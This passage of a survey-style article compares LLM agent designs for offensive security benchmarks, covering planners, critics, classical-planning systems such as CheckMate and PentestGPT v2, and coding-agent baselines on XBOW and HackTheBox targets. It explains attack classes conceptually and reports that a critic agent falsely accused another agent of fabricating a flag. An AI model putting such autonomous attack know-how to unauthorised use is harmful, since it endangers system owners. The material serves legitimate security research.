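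D-CIPHER's score does not reflect the most direct form of this loss, in which an executor or the auto-prompter finds the flag but fails to pass it on. Because this sometimes happened, Udeshi and colleagues counted a challenge as solved if the correct flag appeared anywhere in any agent's record, even if the planner never learned of it. In a real contest, the team would have got no points for such a flag.

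A bad starting prompt can also mislead every agent that comes after it. Without the auto-prompter, D-CIPHER with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 44 challenges instead of 38. It solved six more binary exploitation challenges, while the small changes elsewhere cancelled out. Udeshi and colleagues examined five binary exploitation challenges that it solved only without the auto-prompter:

- In one, a misleading piece of encoded text led the auto-prompter to write a prompt that focused on the wrong part of the program.
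- In two, it learned too little from the files to write a useful prompt.
- In another, its prompt listed the right steps but left out details that the planner needed.
- In the last, its prompt was accurate and detailed, and the planner still failed.

The last case could be bad luck, and only the first shows a wrong idea being passed on. With GPT-4o, D-CIPHER solved two fewer challenges without the auto-prompter, so the evidence does not show that the auto-prompter is harmful in general.

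Later designs differ in how much information their agents share. The system in *When LLMs Team Up* (2026) has a separate executor for each of five kinds of CTF challenge. It saves every command, its output and any resulting files in a shared workspace for a checking component to read. In the network-attack tests in *No One Architecture Fits All* (2026), by contrast, the planner gives the executor only a short code for the tactic, the part of the network and the acceptable risk, and the executor chooses each action. The code is quick to read but has no room for the reasons behind the plan.

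### CTFExplorer: short-lived agents and a critic

*CTFExplorer* (Rani, Milner and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system from several of the same researchers. It puts 40 web challenges on one virtual machine, and the agents have to find the targets and decide which to pursue. One agent first scans the machine for services. A series of short-lived agents then works on each service, and several of these series run in parallel.

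Each agent has a small budget and can request up to four extensions. When it stops, its findings and failed attempts go into a shared record. A supervisor summarises them and writes a task for the next agent, which also receives the earlier record. This addresses one weakness of D-CIPHER, whose executors received information about earlier failures only if the planner passed it on.

After three agents fail on a service, the system adds a critic. The critic can put advice into the current agent's conversation, while the supervisor can only influence the next agent. The system abandons a service after a set number of attempts without a finding of at least medium severity.

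One example with GPT-5.2 shows how the notes can help. The target was a web page that filtered users' input and then passed it to the server's command line. The first agent identified a possible flaw and the second confirmed it. The next two worked out how the filter behaved, and the fifth tried the common ways around it without success. The critic then suggested several untried approaches. These went into the notes for the sixth agent, which used one to get the flag. After the system had accepted the flag, however, the critic wrongly reported that the sixth agent had made up the result.

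The agents solved few of the challenges. Gemini 3 Pro did best, finding 11 of the 40 flags. DeepSeek V4 Pro found eight, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 seven each, and Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen 3.5 five each.

Rani and colleagues also varied the size of the budgets and the number of agents. Services that they counted as solved needed fewer than two agents on average, while failed attempts used between four and nine. They conclude that extra agents mostly prolong failed attempts. The difference is partly due to the design, because a series ends when an agent finds a flag and otherwise continues until it reaches a limit. Changing the limit gives better evidence. With Claude Opus 4.5, the system solved 10 services when the limit was ten or seven agents, and 15 when it was four. But the agents in the four-agent setting also had much larger budgets, which could explain the gain. With GPT-5.2, the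 system solved 25, 22 and 24 services with limits of ten, seven and four agents. These counts must use a looser definition of success than the main test, in which GPT-5.2 found only seven correct flags.

Rani and colleagues do not report how the system performs without the critic or the notes. The example shows that a useful idea can be preserved in a handover, but a single agent with the same total budget might also have found it.

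### How common planners are

*LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 100 peer-reviewed papers on attack and defence, published between January 2023 and March 2026. In 74% of them, the system had a component that produced a plan. This figure overstates how many systems separate planning from acting, because the same model can do both. Only 15% of the papers used the structure closest to D-CIPHER's, in which a manager or planner directs specialised workers. In 22%, the system separated high-level goals from low-level steps, but some of these systems had only one agent. The review left out papers available only as preprints, so the shares may differ in the newest work.

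Many researchers expect planners to help. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* attributes many of its agents' failures to poor long-term planning and weak memory rather than a lack of security knowledge, and suggests that future studies test planners as a possible remedy. Bouchari and colleagues made a more direct comparison in 2026 by running the same 30 web challenges with and without a planner.

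## The same 30 web challenges with and without a planner

Bouchari and colleagues ran each of their own designs three times on every challenge, so their results show both whether an agent can solve a challenge and how often it does. With GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, the designs with and without a planner each solved 19 of the 30 challenges at least once. The planner design solved more of them in all three runs and cost less. But much of that gain came from the evaluator, which the researchers added before the planner.

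### Three designs and a ready-made agent

The 30 challenges come from the XBOW set and cover 14 classes of vulnerability. Ten are easy, 16 medium and four hard, a somewhat harder mix than the full set of 104. The researchers first solved all 30 by hand so they could tell where a failed run had gone wrong.

Each agent received only the web address of its target. It had one tool for shell commands and another for writing and running Python scripts, and had to state a reason whenever it used either. A run ended when the agent submitted a flag, declared the challenge unsolvable or reached 50 steps.

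The simplest design was an executor working alone. The second added the evaluator, which could block an action up to three times before the action went ahead. In the third, a planner wrote a plan for the executor and evaluator after an initial exploration of the target. This planner finished before the executor started, whereas D-CIPHER's planner revises its plan after every task.

For comparison, the researchers ran Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5. They gave it only one run per challenge because its usage limits allowed about three runs a day.

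| Design | Model | Solved at least once | Solved in all three runs | Successful runs | Average steps | Average cost | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executor | GPT-4.1 | 9 of 30 | not reported | not reported | 36.7 | $1.43 | 162 s |
| Executor | GPT-5 | 19 of 30 | 12 | 45 of 90 | 31.6 | $0.90 | 337 s |
| Executor and evaluator | GPT-5 | 19 of 30 | 14 | 50 of 90 | 28.8 | $0.64 | 799 s |
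| Planner, executor and evaluator | GPT-5 | 19 of 30 | 16 | 53 of 90 | 24.1 | $0.59 | 926 s |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.5 | 19 of 30 | one run only | 19 of 30 | 45.5 | $1.26 | 285 s |

The choice of model had the largest effect on the number of challenges solved. With the same scaffold, GPT-5 solved 19 of the 30 challenges, while GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, solved 9. The researchers did not test GPT-4.1 with a planner, so their results can't show whether a weaker model would benefit more from one.

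### Reliability and peak success

The GPT-5 executor working alone succeeded in half of its runs. If it had a 50% chance on every challenge, three runs would produce at least one success on 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5% of the challenges, or about 26 of the 30. It solved 19 at least once, or 63%. The next table compares the expected counts under that assumption with the results.

| Successful runs out of three | Expected at 50% per run | Executor | Executor and evaluator | Planner, executor and evaluator |
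|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.75 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| One | 11.25 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Two | 11.25 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Three | 3.75 | 12 | 14 | 16 |

With each design, most challenges were solved in all three runs or in none. Every design failed all three runs on the same 11 challenges and solved the other 19 at least once, so neither the evaluator nor the planner increased the number of challenges solved at least once. They did raise the success rate on those 19, from 79% of runs for the executor to 88% for the evaluator design and 93% for the planner design.

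*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses the term outcome consistency for whether an agent consistently succeeds or consistently fails when it repeats a task, so an agent that fails every time is also consistent. The executor had the same outcome in all three runs on 23 challenges and the planner design on 27, and each failed 11 of these every time. The gain that matters to a defender is the rise from 12 to 16 challenges solved every time. An attacker with three attempts would have solved 19 challenges with either design, so the planner would only have lowered the cost.

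The improvement in reliability could still be partly luck. An agent with an 80% chance of solving a challenge solves it in all three runs only about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 51%). The planner design solved four more challenges in all three runs than the executor did. Even if those four were the only ones that changed, chance alone would produce a split this one-sided about one time in eight. The steady rise across the three designs makes a real effect more likely, but 30 challenges are too few to measure it well.

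The planner's source of information could also have made its runs more alike. The code, published as SmartData-Polito's *CTF Agent*, saves a report when it first explores a target and by default uses the latest saved report in later runs. If the tests used this default, all three runs started from the same description of the target. According to the paper, however, the runs were independent and shared no memory.

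Claude Code solved 19 of the 30 challenges with one attempt at each, about as many as the other designs solved with three. In a single round of 30, the planner design averaged 17.7 successes and the lone executor averaged 15. Claude Code might have solved more than 19 with three attempts, but its lead of 1.3 challenges over the planner design's average is well within chance, and it also used a different model. The comparison shows that a product not built for security work can compete with purpose-built agents, but not which scaffold is better.

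### What the evaluator and planner each added

Adding the evaluator produced five more successful runs and cut the average cost by 26 cents. Adding the planner produced three more and saved another 5 cents. Each addition raised the number of challenges solved in all three runs by two. The planner had the larger effect only on the number of steps, which it reduced by 4.7, compared with 2.8 for the evaluator.

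Bouchari and colleagues conclude that the planner brought the largest improvement of any component. Their results support this for steps, but not for cost or successful runs. They didn't test a planner without an evaluator, so the planner's effect on its own is unknown.

Adding the evaluator more than doubled the average run time, from 337 to 799 seconds, and the planner added about two more minutes. The average cost divided by the share of successful runs was $1.80 per success for the executor alone, $1.15 with the evaluator, and $1.00 with both the evaluator and the planner. Claude Code cost about $1.99 per success but finished in less than a third of the time the planner design took.

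The planner design used fewer steps mainly because it stopped sooner when it failed, and partly because it failed less often. The executor's 90 runs took about 2,840 steps in total. If its 45 failures all reached the 50-step limit, its successes took about 13 steps each. The planner design took about 2,170 steps in total, and its 37 failures averaged around 40, which also leaves about 13 for each success. So the plan did not noticeably shorten successful runs.

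It is less clear how the evaluator helped. On medium challenges without a planner, it rejected an average of three actions in solved runs and seven in unsolved ones. But the unsolved runs were also twice as long, 44 steps instead of 22, so the rejection rates were similar, at 14% for solved runs and 16% for unsolved ones. This gives little support to the researchers' suggestion that failing agents got caught in a loop of rejected actions and corrections. On easy challenges, the evaluator rejected a smaller share of actions in unsolved runs than in solved ones. These results show little sign that it could detect when a run as a whole was failing, which is unsurprising because it saw each action in isolation.

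### Aimless enumeration

Without a planner, the executor often tried one plausible idea after another without following up on what it had already found. The researchers call this "scholar-like enumeration", a form of aimless enumeration, in which an agent works through possible locations or attacks with no plan that connects them.

In one successful run, for example, the website let users open other people's orders by changing the order number, a flaw called an insecure direct object reference. The agent confirmed the flaw at step 9, then spent six steps on unrelated guesses, such as whether the site had a hidden administration page. It later went back to the flaw and searched through the order numbers, finding the flag at step 22.

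The other run failed. The challenge involved cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to deliver a script that runs in a visitor's browser. The site filtered its input to prevent this. By step 31 the agent had found and confirmed a gap in the filter, but never used it. Instead, it searched the site's image files for a flag, and at one point pursued a chance match of three letters in an image's data. It was still searching images when it reached the 50-step limit.

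In both runs, the agent already had the finding it needed and did not act on it. A plan can help because it gives the executor a next step after a discovery and gives the evaluator a reason to reject a detour. The planner design's failed runs were shorter, which fits this explanation. But the researchers did not count how often aimless enumeration occurred in each design, so the main evidence that planning reduces it is two examples and the step totals.

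### The 11 unsolved challenges

The planner identified the vulnerability in 23 of the 30 challenges and missed it in seven. The executor used the planner's plan to capture the flag in 19 of those 23 and failed in the other four. Bouchari and colleagues conclude that recognising the vulnerability is the main bottleneck, since the executor could usually carry out a correct plan.

They name five classes in which both the planner design and Claude Code consistently failed. These classes contain 11 challenges, which matches the number that went unsolved:

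- Cross-site scripting (three challenges)
- Command injection, which makes a server run an attacker's commands (three)
- Business logic (three)
- Blind SQL injection, in which an attacker manipulates a database query but has to infer the answer indirectly (one)
- A race condition, which depends on the timing of several requests (one)

The planner recognised all three cross-site scripting challenges but failed to solve them, and they account for three of its four failures at the execution stage. The researchers attribute these failures to the lack of a browser, which the agents needed to load the page and run its scripts. This is a limit of the test environment rather than of the model's reasoning. However, the missing browser doesn't fully explain the failed run described above, because the agent turned to image files without trying the gap it had found.

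Business logic flaws are errors in how a process works, such as letting a shop's customers skip the payment step. Each request may look normal, so the agent has to understand what the site is supposed to do to find the flaw. The agents mostly looked for familiar technical faults instead.

The race condition required several actions at nearly the same moment. The researchers point out that their agents work one step at a time. But the agents had a tool for running Python scripts, and a single script can send several requests at once. Claude Code could also have started several sub-agents. The more basic problem was probably that neither system identified timing as important.

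The paper attributes the failures on blind SQL injection and command injection to long exchanges in which each attempt depended on the last answer and the agent lost track of what it was doing as the record filled up. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the planner's results. If the three cross-site scripting challenges account for all but one of the execution failures, the planner can have recognised at most one of the four challenges in these two classes. On the other three or more, the agent would have lacked a correct plan from the start.

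### Retests with newer agents

All the stronger agents stopped at 19, so Bouchari and colleagues suggest that the cause is "fundamental limitations in how LLMs reason about security" rather than the agents' architecture, though they accept that a browser and support for parallel actions would remove some of the barriers. Later tests are strong evidence against a fixed limit.

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), from the US research organisation RAND, provides an indirect test. In this randomised trial, 157 people attempted three chains of attack tasks. Half had access to AI models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Nearly all the participants failed the more difficult chains, with or without AI.

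RAND then gave the same challenges to Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models solved every challenge in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained no meaningful security knowledge, and people intervened only when a process stopped responding.

The retest shows how quickly tasks can go from very difficult to cheap and routine. It does not show that Claude Code could now solve the 11 XBOW challenges, because RAND used different tasks. The retest also used newer models than RAND's earlier study and had them carry out the attacks themselves instead of advising a person. In one case, a model used another model's earlier progress on the target, so not every success started from a clean system.

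A more direct test came in July 2026, when *Baselines Before Architecture* (Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary, 2026) ran general-purpose coding agents on all 104 XBOW challenges, which include the 30. The agents received only a web address, and each run had a new random flag. The study ran OpenAI's Codex twice on the full set with each of three models, with no added security instructions.

| Model in Codex | First pass | Second pass | Solved at least once | Spending limit per challenge |
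|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70 of 104 | 70 of 104 | 81 | $0.75 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84 of 104 | 82 of 104 | 92 | $1.50 |
| GPT-5.5 | 96 of 104 | 96 of 104 | 99 | $5.00 |

Codex with GPT-5.5 left only five challenges unsolved after two passes, so it solved at least six of the 11 that the earlier agents had failed to solve. It solved every command injection challenge in both passes and succeeded in about 96% of its cross-site scripting runs.

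GPT-5, the model that Bouchari and colleagues used, could already often get past some of the supposed barriers. On the seven challenges that XBOW labels as business logic, Codex with GPT-5 succeeded in 11 of 14 runs. If the three business logic challenges in the smaller study are among these seven, Codex must have solved at least two of those three. It also succeeded in 72% of its runs on cross-site scripting, though the full set has 23 such challenges and some may be easier than the three in the smaller study.

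These figures have some weaknesses. The spending limit rose with each model, although GPT-5.5 solved 89 challenges for no more than $0.75 each. The researchers had to repair about 40 of the targets, so their versions may differ from those in the earlier study. XBOW's challenges have also been public since 2024. According to Waisman, the company included a marker string and asked developers to keep the files out of training data, but it could not enforce the request. New random flags stop a model from reciting an old answer, but it could still remember how a challenge works, so some of the improvement may come from familiarity with the tasks.

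The description of agents as below human level is also out of date. Codex with GPT-5.5 averaged 92.3% per pass, while the best professional in de Moor's 2024 test scored 85%.

### Coding agents as a baseline

If a specialised agent with a new model beats an older system, the model alone may account for the gain. Dhakal and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should compare each specialised agent with a general-purpose coding agent that uses the same model.

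They applied this test to MAPTA, a system described in *Multi-Agent Penetration Testing AI for the Web* (2025) that has separate roles for coordinating an attack, carrying it out and checking the result. With GPT-5, MAPTA solved 80 of the 104 challenges (76.9%), while Codex averaged 67.3% per pass with the same model. MAPTA also cost less, at 21 cents per challenge compared with 27. Codex solved 81 challenges across its two passes combined, so a second attempt made up the difference in coverage at roughly twice the cost.

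MAPTA's lead of almost ten percentage points suggests that its structure helped, but the comparison is imperfect because Dhakal and colleagues took MAPTA's score from the earlier paper and did not rerun MAPTA on their repaired targets. Using a newer model made a larger difference, with Codex improving by 25 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

More specialisation does not always help. AWE, which has separate procedures for particular kinds of web flaw, solved 51.9% of the challenges (*AWE*, 2026). The whole set cost $7.73 to run, against $21.38 for MAPTA. The two systems used different models, so their scores do not isolate the effect of the design.

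Security advice in the prompt did not help Codex either. Codex with GPT-5 solved 70 challenges in each pass with its normal prompt. With two prompts written for security work, it solved between 58 and 68 and cost more. A planner that adds only general advice may therefore not improve on the agent's own approach.

The comparison also depends on the baseline. OpenCode and Pi, two other general-purpose coding agents, solved between 46 and 58 challenges per pass with GPT-5, so a specialised system could look much better against either of them than against Codex. Codex spent more than twice as much per pass as the others, partly because it explored for longer before stopping.

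Even the strongest baseline, Codex with GPT-5, was inconsistent from run to run. It solved 70 challenges in each of two passes, but only 59 were solved both times, and another 22 were solved in just one pass. Failures cost an average of 51 cents, compared with 15 cents for successes. With GPT-5.5, the averages were $3.47 and 44 cents. Better models had solved most of the challenges that stopped the earlier agents, but a planner that detects a hopeless approach early could still save much of the cost.

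## Planning by explicit search: CheckMate and PentestGPT v2

In D-CIPHER and in Bouchari and colleagues' planner design, a language model writes the plan as prose. Because the plan is only text in a prompt, an agent can forget a step, repeat one or try one before it is possible. CheckMate and PentestGPT v2 keep the state of the attack outside the model, in a data structure that ordinary code can search. Both did much better than older security agents, but their advantage over plain coding agents is smaller. PentestGPT v2 leads plain coding agents by only a few percentage points on the XBOW web challenges.

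### Classical planning

Classical planning is a branch of AI decades older than language models. A planning problem consists of the facts that hold at the start, the available actions and a goal. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before it can be taken, and effects, which are the facts it changes.

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, use parcel delivery as an example. In a slightly expanded version, a truck and a package are both in Paris, a route links Paris and London, and the goal is to have the package in London. There are three actions:

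| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Load | Truck and package are in the same city | Package is in the truck |
| Drive | A route links the truck's city to another | Truck is in the other city |
| Unload | Package is in the truck | Package is in the truck's city |

A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from the starting facts to the goal. In Paris, the planner can load the package or drive. If it drives first, the package stays behind and the only possible action is to drive back, which returns to a state the search has already reached. If it loads the package first, it can then drive to London and unload, which reaches the goal.

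Such a planner never proposes an action whose preconditions are false. A complete planner also finds a plan whenever one exists, given enough time and memory. Both guarantees hold only for the world as described to the planner. If a route is closed and the description omits this, a plan that uses the route will fail.

In a penetration test, one effect of a scan might be that the tester learns which program a server runs. Knowing this is a precondition for looking up the program's known flaws. Classical planning assumes that every effect is known in advance, but nobody knows what a scan will find until it has run. Earlier planners for security work therefore used simplified networks or produced abstract plans that a person had to turn into commands.

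### How CheckMate divides the work

CheckMate allows an action's effects to remain unknown until the action has run. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning*, describe its loop:

1. The planner starts with the known facts, which may be little more than the target's address. If these facts already allow a complete path to the goal, CheckMate follows it.
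2. Otherwise, the planner lists the actions that are possible now.
3. A language model picks one action from the list.
4. A language-model agent carries out the action, following a short prompt written for it. The prompt supplies the form of the command, and the planner fills in details such as the address.
5. A component called the perceptor turns the output into new facts. It uses fixed rules for structured output and a language model for everything else.

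The loop repeats until CheckMate reaches the goal or has no actions left to try. The language model still influences the strategy at the third step, but only by choosing from the actions that the planner identifies as possible.

The planner also depends on the model's reading of the results. If the perceptor misreads an output, the planner will reason correctly from a false fact. The published algorithm never removes facts, so a dropped connection would apparently stay recorded as open. AEGIS's session checks are meant to catch this error.

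In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, the target was an old version of a messaging server. CheckMate gained full control in three steps by scanning all the ports, checking the server's web page for the exact version and running a ready-made attack for that version. Claude Code took 26 steps. It gave up on a scan that had failed only for lack of permissions and wrote its own scanning scripts instead. It then scanned increasingly large groups of ports and switched between several attacks before finishing any of them.

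### CheckMate's results

Wang and colleagues randomly sampled 120 targets from Vulhub, a public collection of containers that run software with known flaws. They renamed the containers so that agents could not recognise them by name. They recorded how far each agent got through a series of milestones, from finding the running services to taking over the machine.

The paper compares CheckMate with four existing security systems (PentestGPT, PentestAgent, CAI and AutoPentester) and three general-purpose coding agents. CheckMate gained an interactive session on the target in 88% of its attempts. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 came second, and the paper reports that CheckMate improved on its success rate by more than 20%. The other baselines rarely got beyond obtaining a possible attack.

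Those weaker baselines did not all use the same model. Codex, for example, ran on o4-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025. Claude Code's result depended on both its scaffold and its model. When Wang and colleagues replaced Sonnet 4.5 with o4-mini, or Claude Code with another agent program, the resulting agent never even confirmed which service was vulnerable. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 is therefore the only baseline that gives much evidence about the value of CheckMate's planner.

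The cost and time comparison covers 20 tasks that both systems could solve, using the same model. The last two rows give the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) across three runs of the same task.

| Measure | CheckMate | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | $0.68 | about $1.45 |
| Average time | 7.75 minutes | about 17 minutes |
| Tasks solved in all three runs | 100% | 75% |
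| Variation in cost | 0.129 | 0.451 |
| Variation in time | 0.093 | 0.325 |

The 100% must come from tasks that suited CheckMate, since it gained a session in only 88% of attempts on the full set. The cost comparison also leaves out failed attempts, which are often the most expensive. Still, the gain in consistency is larger than the one Bouchari and colleagues found with a prose plan on web challenges.

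The most useful comparison is between CheckMate and Claude Code with either of two simpler kinds of help. One version of Claude Code could search a database of more than 14,000 security tools and scripts. The other kept its plan in a structured file, which it updated after every command. Both kinds of help improved Claude Code's results, but CheckMate was still the cheapest and fastest on the 20 tasks. All the versions solved every task at least once in three runs, so on these tasks explicit planning improved efficiency and consistency without extending what the agent could do. No version had CheckMate's prewritten commands without its planner, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the commands and how much from the search.

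### The limits of hand-written actions

When CheckMate runs out of actions, its algorithm reports that the challenge is unsolvable, which means only that it found no solution with the actions in its library. Vulhub is a favourable test for CheckMate because its targets have published flaws, and security tools often include ready-made attacks for them. Business logic flaws are particular to one site, so a library is unlikely to contain actions for them.

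Broader actions, such as "examine this web page", give the language model more freedom, but the planner can then predict less of what will happen, and the model has to do more of the reasoning. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that fixed lists of actions and facts are too restrictive for penetration testing in general, and leave the problem to future work.

Language models could write the planner's actions. Cui, Scotti and Mirandola (2026) argue in *CVE2AP* that experts can't keep hand-written planning models up to date as new flaws appear. They gave six models the public descriptions of 21 flaws and asked them to write each attack in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), the standard language for planning problems. GPT-5.5 did best. It wrote valid PDDL in 86.9% of cases, and a classical planner could find a path to the goal in 78.6%. Returning the planner's error messages to the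 model helped most, raising the share of valid output by up to 49 percentage points.

A path that exists in PDDL may not exist on a real machine, and Cui and colleagues did not run the attacks. They used another language model to check whether the descriptions were faithful to the flaws, and it judged that 93.1% of GPT-5.5's were. Only 78.6% had any solution, so the checker must have approved some that had none. Each description also covered only one flaw, whereas planners are useful mainly because they can chain many steps. Writing descriptions automatically may therefore ease the shortage of actions, but it hasn't yet removed it.

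### Two kinds of failure

PentestGPT v2, released in February 2026, uses a looser form of search that doesn't require a complete list of actions. Its design is based on a study in *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, in which Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) sorted 200 failed runs, 40 from each of five existing systems, into two types.

In a Type A failure, the agent has the right idea but can't carry it out, for example because it lacks a tool or gets a command's syntax wrong. These made up 42% of the failures. Better tools should prevent them. When the researchers gave the original PentestGPT more documentation for its tools, its score on XBOW rose from 27% to 38%.

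In a Type B failure, the agent has what it needs but manages the attack badly. It may forget a password it found earlier, commit too soon to one approach, or keep exploring without acting on what it has found. Type B accounted for 58% of all failures and 79% of those on a network of several machines, where an attack takes five to ten steps. On XBOW, where most tasks take one to three steps, 68% of failures were Type A.

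The two types are harder to tell apart in practice. In *From Assistant to Agent*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied failed runs of three systems, including EnIGMA, on 20 tasks with known flaws. They identified nine causes of failure and allowed several for each run, because one error often leads to another. In one run, EnIGMA with GPT-4.1 attributed the named flaw to the wrong program and then kept looking for pages of a program that wasn't there. This long, aimless search looks like poor planning, but it began with an error of knowledge.

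### Estimating difficulty

Deng and colleagues trace Type B failures to one missing ability: the agents can't tell how hard an approach is while they are pursuing it. PentestGPT v2 therefore calculates a difficulty index for each branch of the attack from four quantities, all between 0 and 1:

- **Horizon (H)** is the number of steps left to the goal, as estimated by the language model. In a pilot study the estimates were off by 4.2 steps on average but ranked situations fairly well, so the system uses only how a branch compares with the others.
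- **Evidence confidence (E)** is the average strength of the findings along the branch. A working login scores 1.0, a confirmed flaw with an available attack 0.8, a software version with known flaws 0.5, and a guess 0.3.
- **Context load (C)** is the share of the model's context window already in use. In the researchers' tests, models followed instructions correctly 94% of the time at moderate loads, but only 61% of the time when the window was 80% full.
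- **Success rate (S)** is the share of past attempts on the branch that worked, smoothed so that a few early results don't count too heavily.

The index is a weighted sum:

difficulty = 0.3H + 0.3(1 − E) + 0.2C + 0.2(1 − S)

Suppose a branch has H = 0.5, E = 0.475, C = 0.2 and S = 0.5, which gives a difficulty of about 0.45. If several attempts then fail, S might drop to 0.2 while H rises to 1 and C to 0.3, which raises the difficulty to about 0.68.

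The agent attacks when the index is below 0.3 and gathers more information when it is above 0.6. Between those values, the language model receives the numbers and chooses what to do. If the index is above 0.8 after more than three attempts, the system drops the branch but can reopen it when a new password turns up elsewhere.

The threshold for dropping a branch is hard to reach with these weights. The lowest evidence score is 0.3, and the system tries to keep the context load at or below 40%. At that load the index can't exceed 0.79, even if every attempt has failed. Yet Deng and colleagues report that the agent dropped an average of 4.2 branches per machine in one set of tests. Either the agent's context was often much fuller than intended or the program differs from the published formula.

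### Searching the tree

The system stores the attack as a tree, whose nodes are findings, untested ideas and completed actions. To decide where to work next, it gives each node a score:

score = promise + √2 × √(ln N / n) − 0.5 × difficulty

Promise is an estimate between 0 and 1 of how likely the node is to lead to a successful attack. The language model sets the first value, and the program raises or lowers it after each result. N is the total number of actions so far and n is the number taken in that node's part of the tree, so the middle term is larger for branches that have received fewer actions. After 20 actions, a branch that received ten of them gets a bonus of 0.77, while one that received two gets 1.73. This difference is almost as large as the full range of promise, so the search spreads its early attempts widely.

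On 13 practice machines, the original PentestGPT explored an average of 3.2 branches and went 12.4 steps along one before changing course, while PentestGPT v2 explored 7.8 branches and changed course after 5.1 steps. On one machine, the original agent found a scrambled password and tried 47 times to recover it. PentestGPT v2 also failed at first, but the rising difficulty led it to look for other ways to log in, and it found a flaw in how the site compared passwords.

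The same rule can make the agent give up when persistence is needed. One machine used a custom protocol with no public documentation. PentestGPT v2 identified the right service but abandoned it after three failed attempts, because the index can't distinguish a hopeless approach from an unfamiliar one.

### Five systems on three benchmarks

Deng and colleagues compared PentestGPT v2 with four older systems on the 104 XBOW challenges, the 13 practice machines and GOAD, a practice network of five Windows machines. The table gives the results with extended reasoning switched on, first for GPT-5.2 and then for Claude Opus 4.5.

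| System | XBOW solved | Machines fully controlled, of 13 | GOAD machines compromised, of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PentestGPT | 53%, 54% | 8, 7 | 1, 2 |
| AutoPT | 50%, 51% | 7, 8 | 1, 1 |
| PentestAgent | 61%, 60% | 9, 9 | 2, 2 |
| VulnBot | 56%, 58% | 9, 9 | 2, 2 |
| PentestGPT v2 | 85%, 91% | 12, 12 | 4, 4 |

The XBOW figures for PentestGPT v2 are the best of three trials, and its averages were 83% and 89%. Its lead is too large and too consistent to be due to chance. PentestGPT v2 also entered a live HackTheBox contest in 2025 and compromised 10 of 13 new machines, including all eight rated easy or medium but neither of the two in the hardest category.

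To see which parts mattered, the researchers started with a plain shell agent using GPT-5.2 and added one part at a time:

| Version | XBOW | 13 machines | GOAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain shell | 54% | 8 | 2 |
| With better tools | 68% | 9 | 2 |
| With tree search and difficulty estimate as well | 77% | 11 | 3 |
| With memory outside the model as well | 85% | 12 | 4 |

Better tools helped most on XBOW and not at all on GOAD, which fits the division into Type A and Type B failures. But search and memory each added only one machine on GOAD. Since the researchers always added the parts in the same order, the table doesn't show what memory would have achieved without search.

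It also does not separate the effect of the difficulty estimate from that of the tree search. The 30 older runs that the researchers used to tune the system provide some evidence on this. The agent completed 68.4% of subtasks with the difficulty term removed from the node score, compared with 73.8% at the chosen setting. A gain of about five points is plausible, but it probably overstates the estimate's benefit because the researchers chose the setting on the same data.

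### Comparison with coding agents

The plain shell agent in that test was a weak baseline. Dhakal and colleagues found that Codex with GPT-5.2 solved an average of 79.8% of the XBOW challenges. PentestGPT v2 scored lower than this when it had its tools and tree search but not its memory. Many of the gains in the table may therefore come from supplying abilities that a good coding agent already has.

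Dhakal and colleagues report that PentestGPT v2 leads Codex by 5.2 percentage points, based on its best score of 85%. Its average score is 83%, which would reduce the lead to about three points. As with MAPTA, they did not rerun PentestGPT v2 on their repaired targets, so with a difference this small, it is uncertain which system performs better.

A retest on harder machines also found little difference between PentestGPT v2 and Claude Code. *MazeRunner* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) ran both on ten HackTheBox machines released between February and April 2026, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the same token budget for each. PentestGPT v2 completed 36.2% of the subtasks and Claude Code 34.2%. Each gained ordinary user access on two machines and full control of none. Li and colleagues report that PentestGPT v2 runs on Claude Code, so the comparison is close to a direct test of PentestGPT v2's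 planner.

Li and colleagues attribute the gap between their retest and the original results to contamination. They say the earlier tests considered only the release dates of official solutions, while the agent could search the web for unofficial ones. In the retest, they told the agents not to use published solutions and checked the records.

They also had a competing system to promote, MazeRunner, which keeps tasks and clues in an external store and has a separate model review each failure. It completed 47.7% of the subtasks, gained at least user access on six of the ten machines and took full control of two. Ten machines are too few to settle the question, but if the result holds up, keeping state outside the model may still be worthwhile, even though PentestGPT v2's version of the idea added little in this test.

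### Will stronger models plan well enough alone?

The best language models are no longer bad at formal planning problems, though much of the case for an external planner rests on the claim that language models plan badly. Corrêa and colleagues tested models on 360 new problems of the kind used in planning competitions. GPT-3.5 solved none, GPT-4.1 solved 20, GPT-5 solved 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245. The best classical planner solved 234. Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 when all the names were replaced with random strings, so it wasn't relying mainly on familiar words.

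Classical planners still have the advantage of producing plans that are valid by construction, and they often need only seconds on one processor core, while the models need large clusters of specialised chips. The competition problems state every fact and action in advance, so success on them doesn't show that a model can keep track of an attack in which it discovers facts one at a time.

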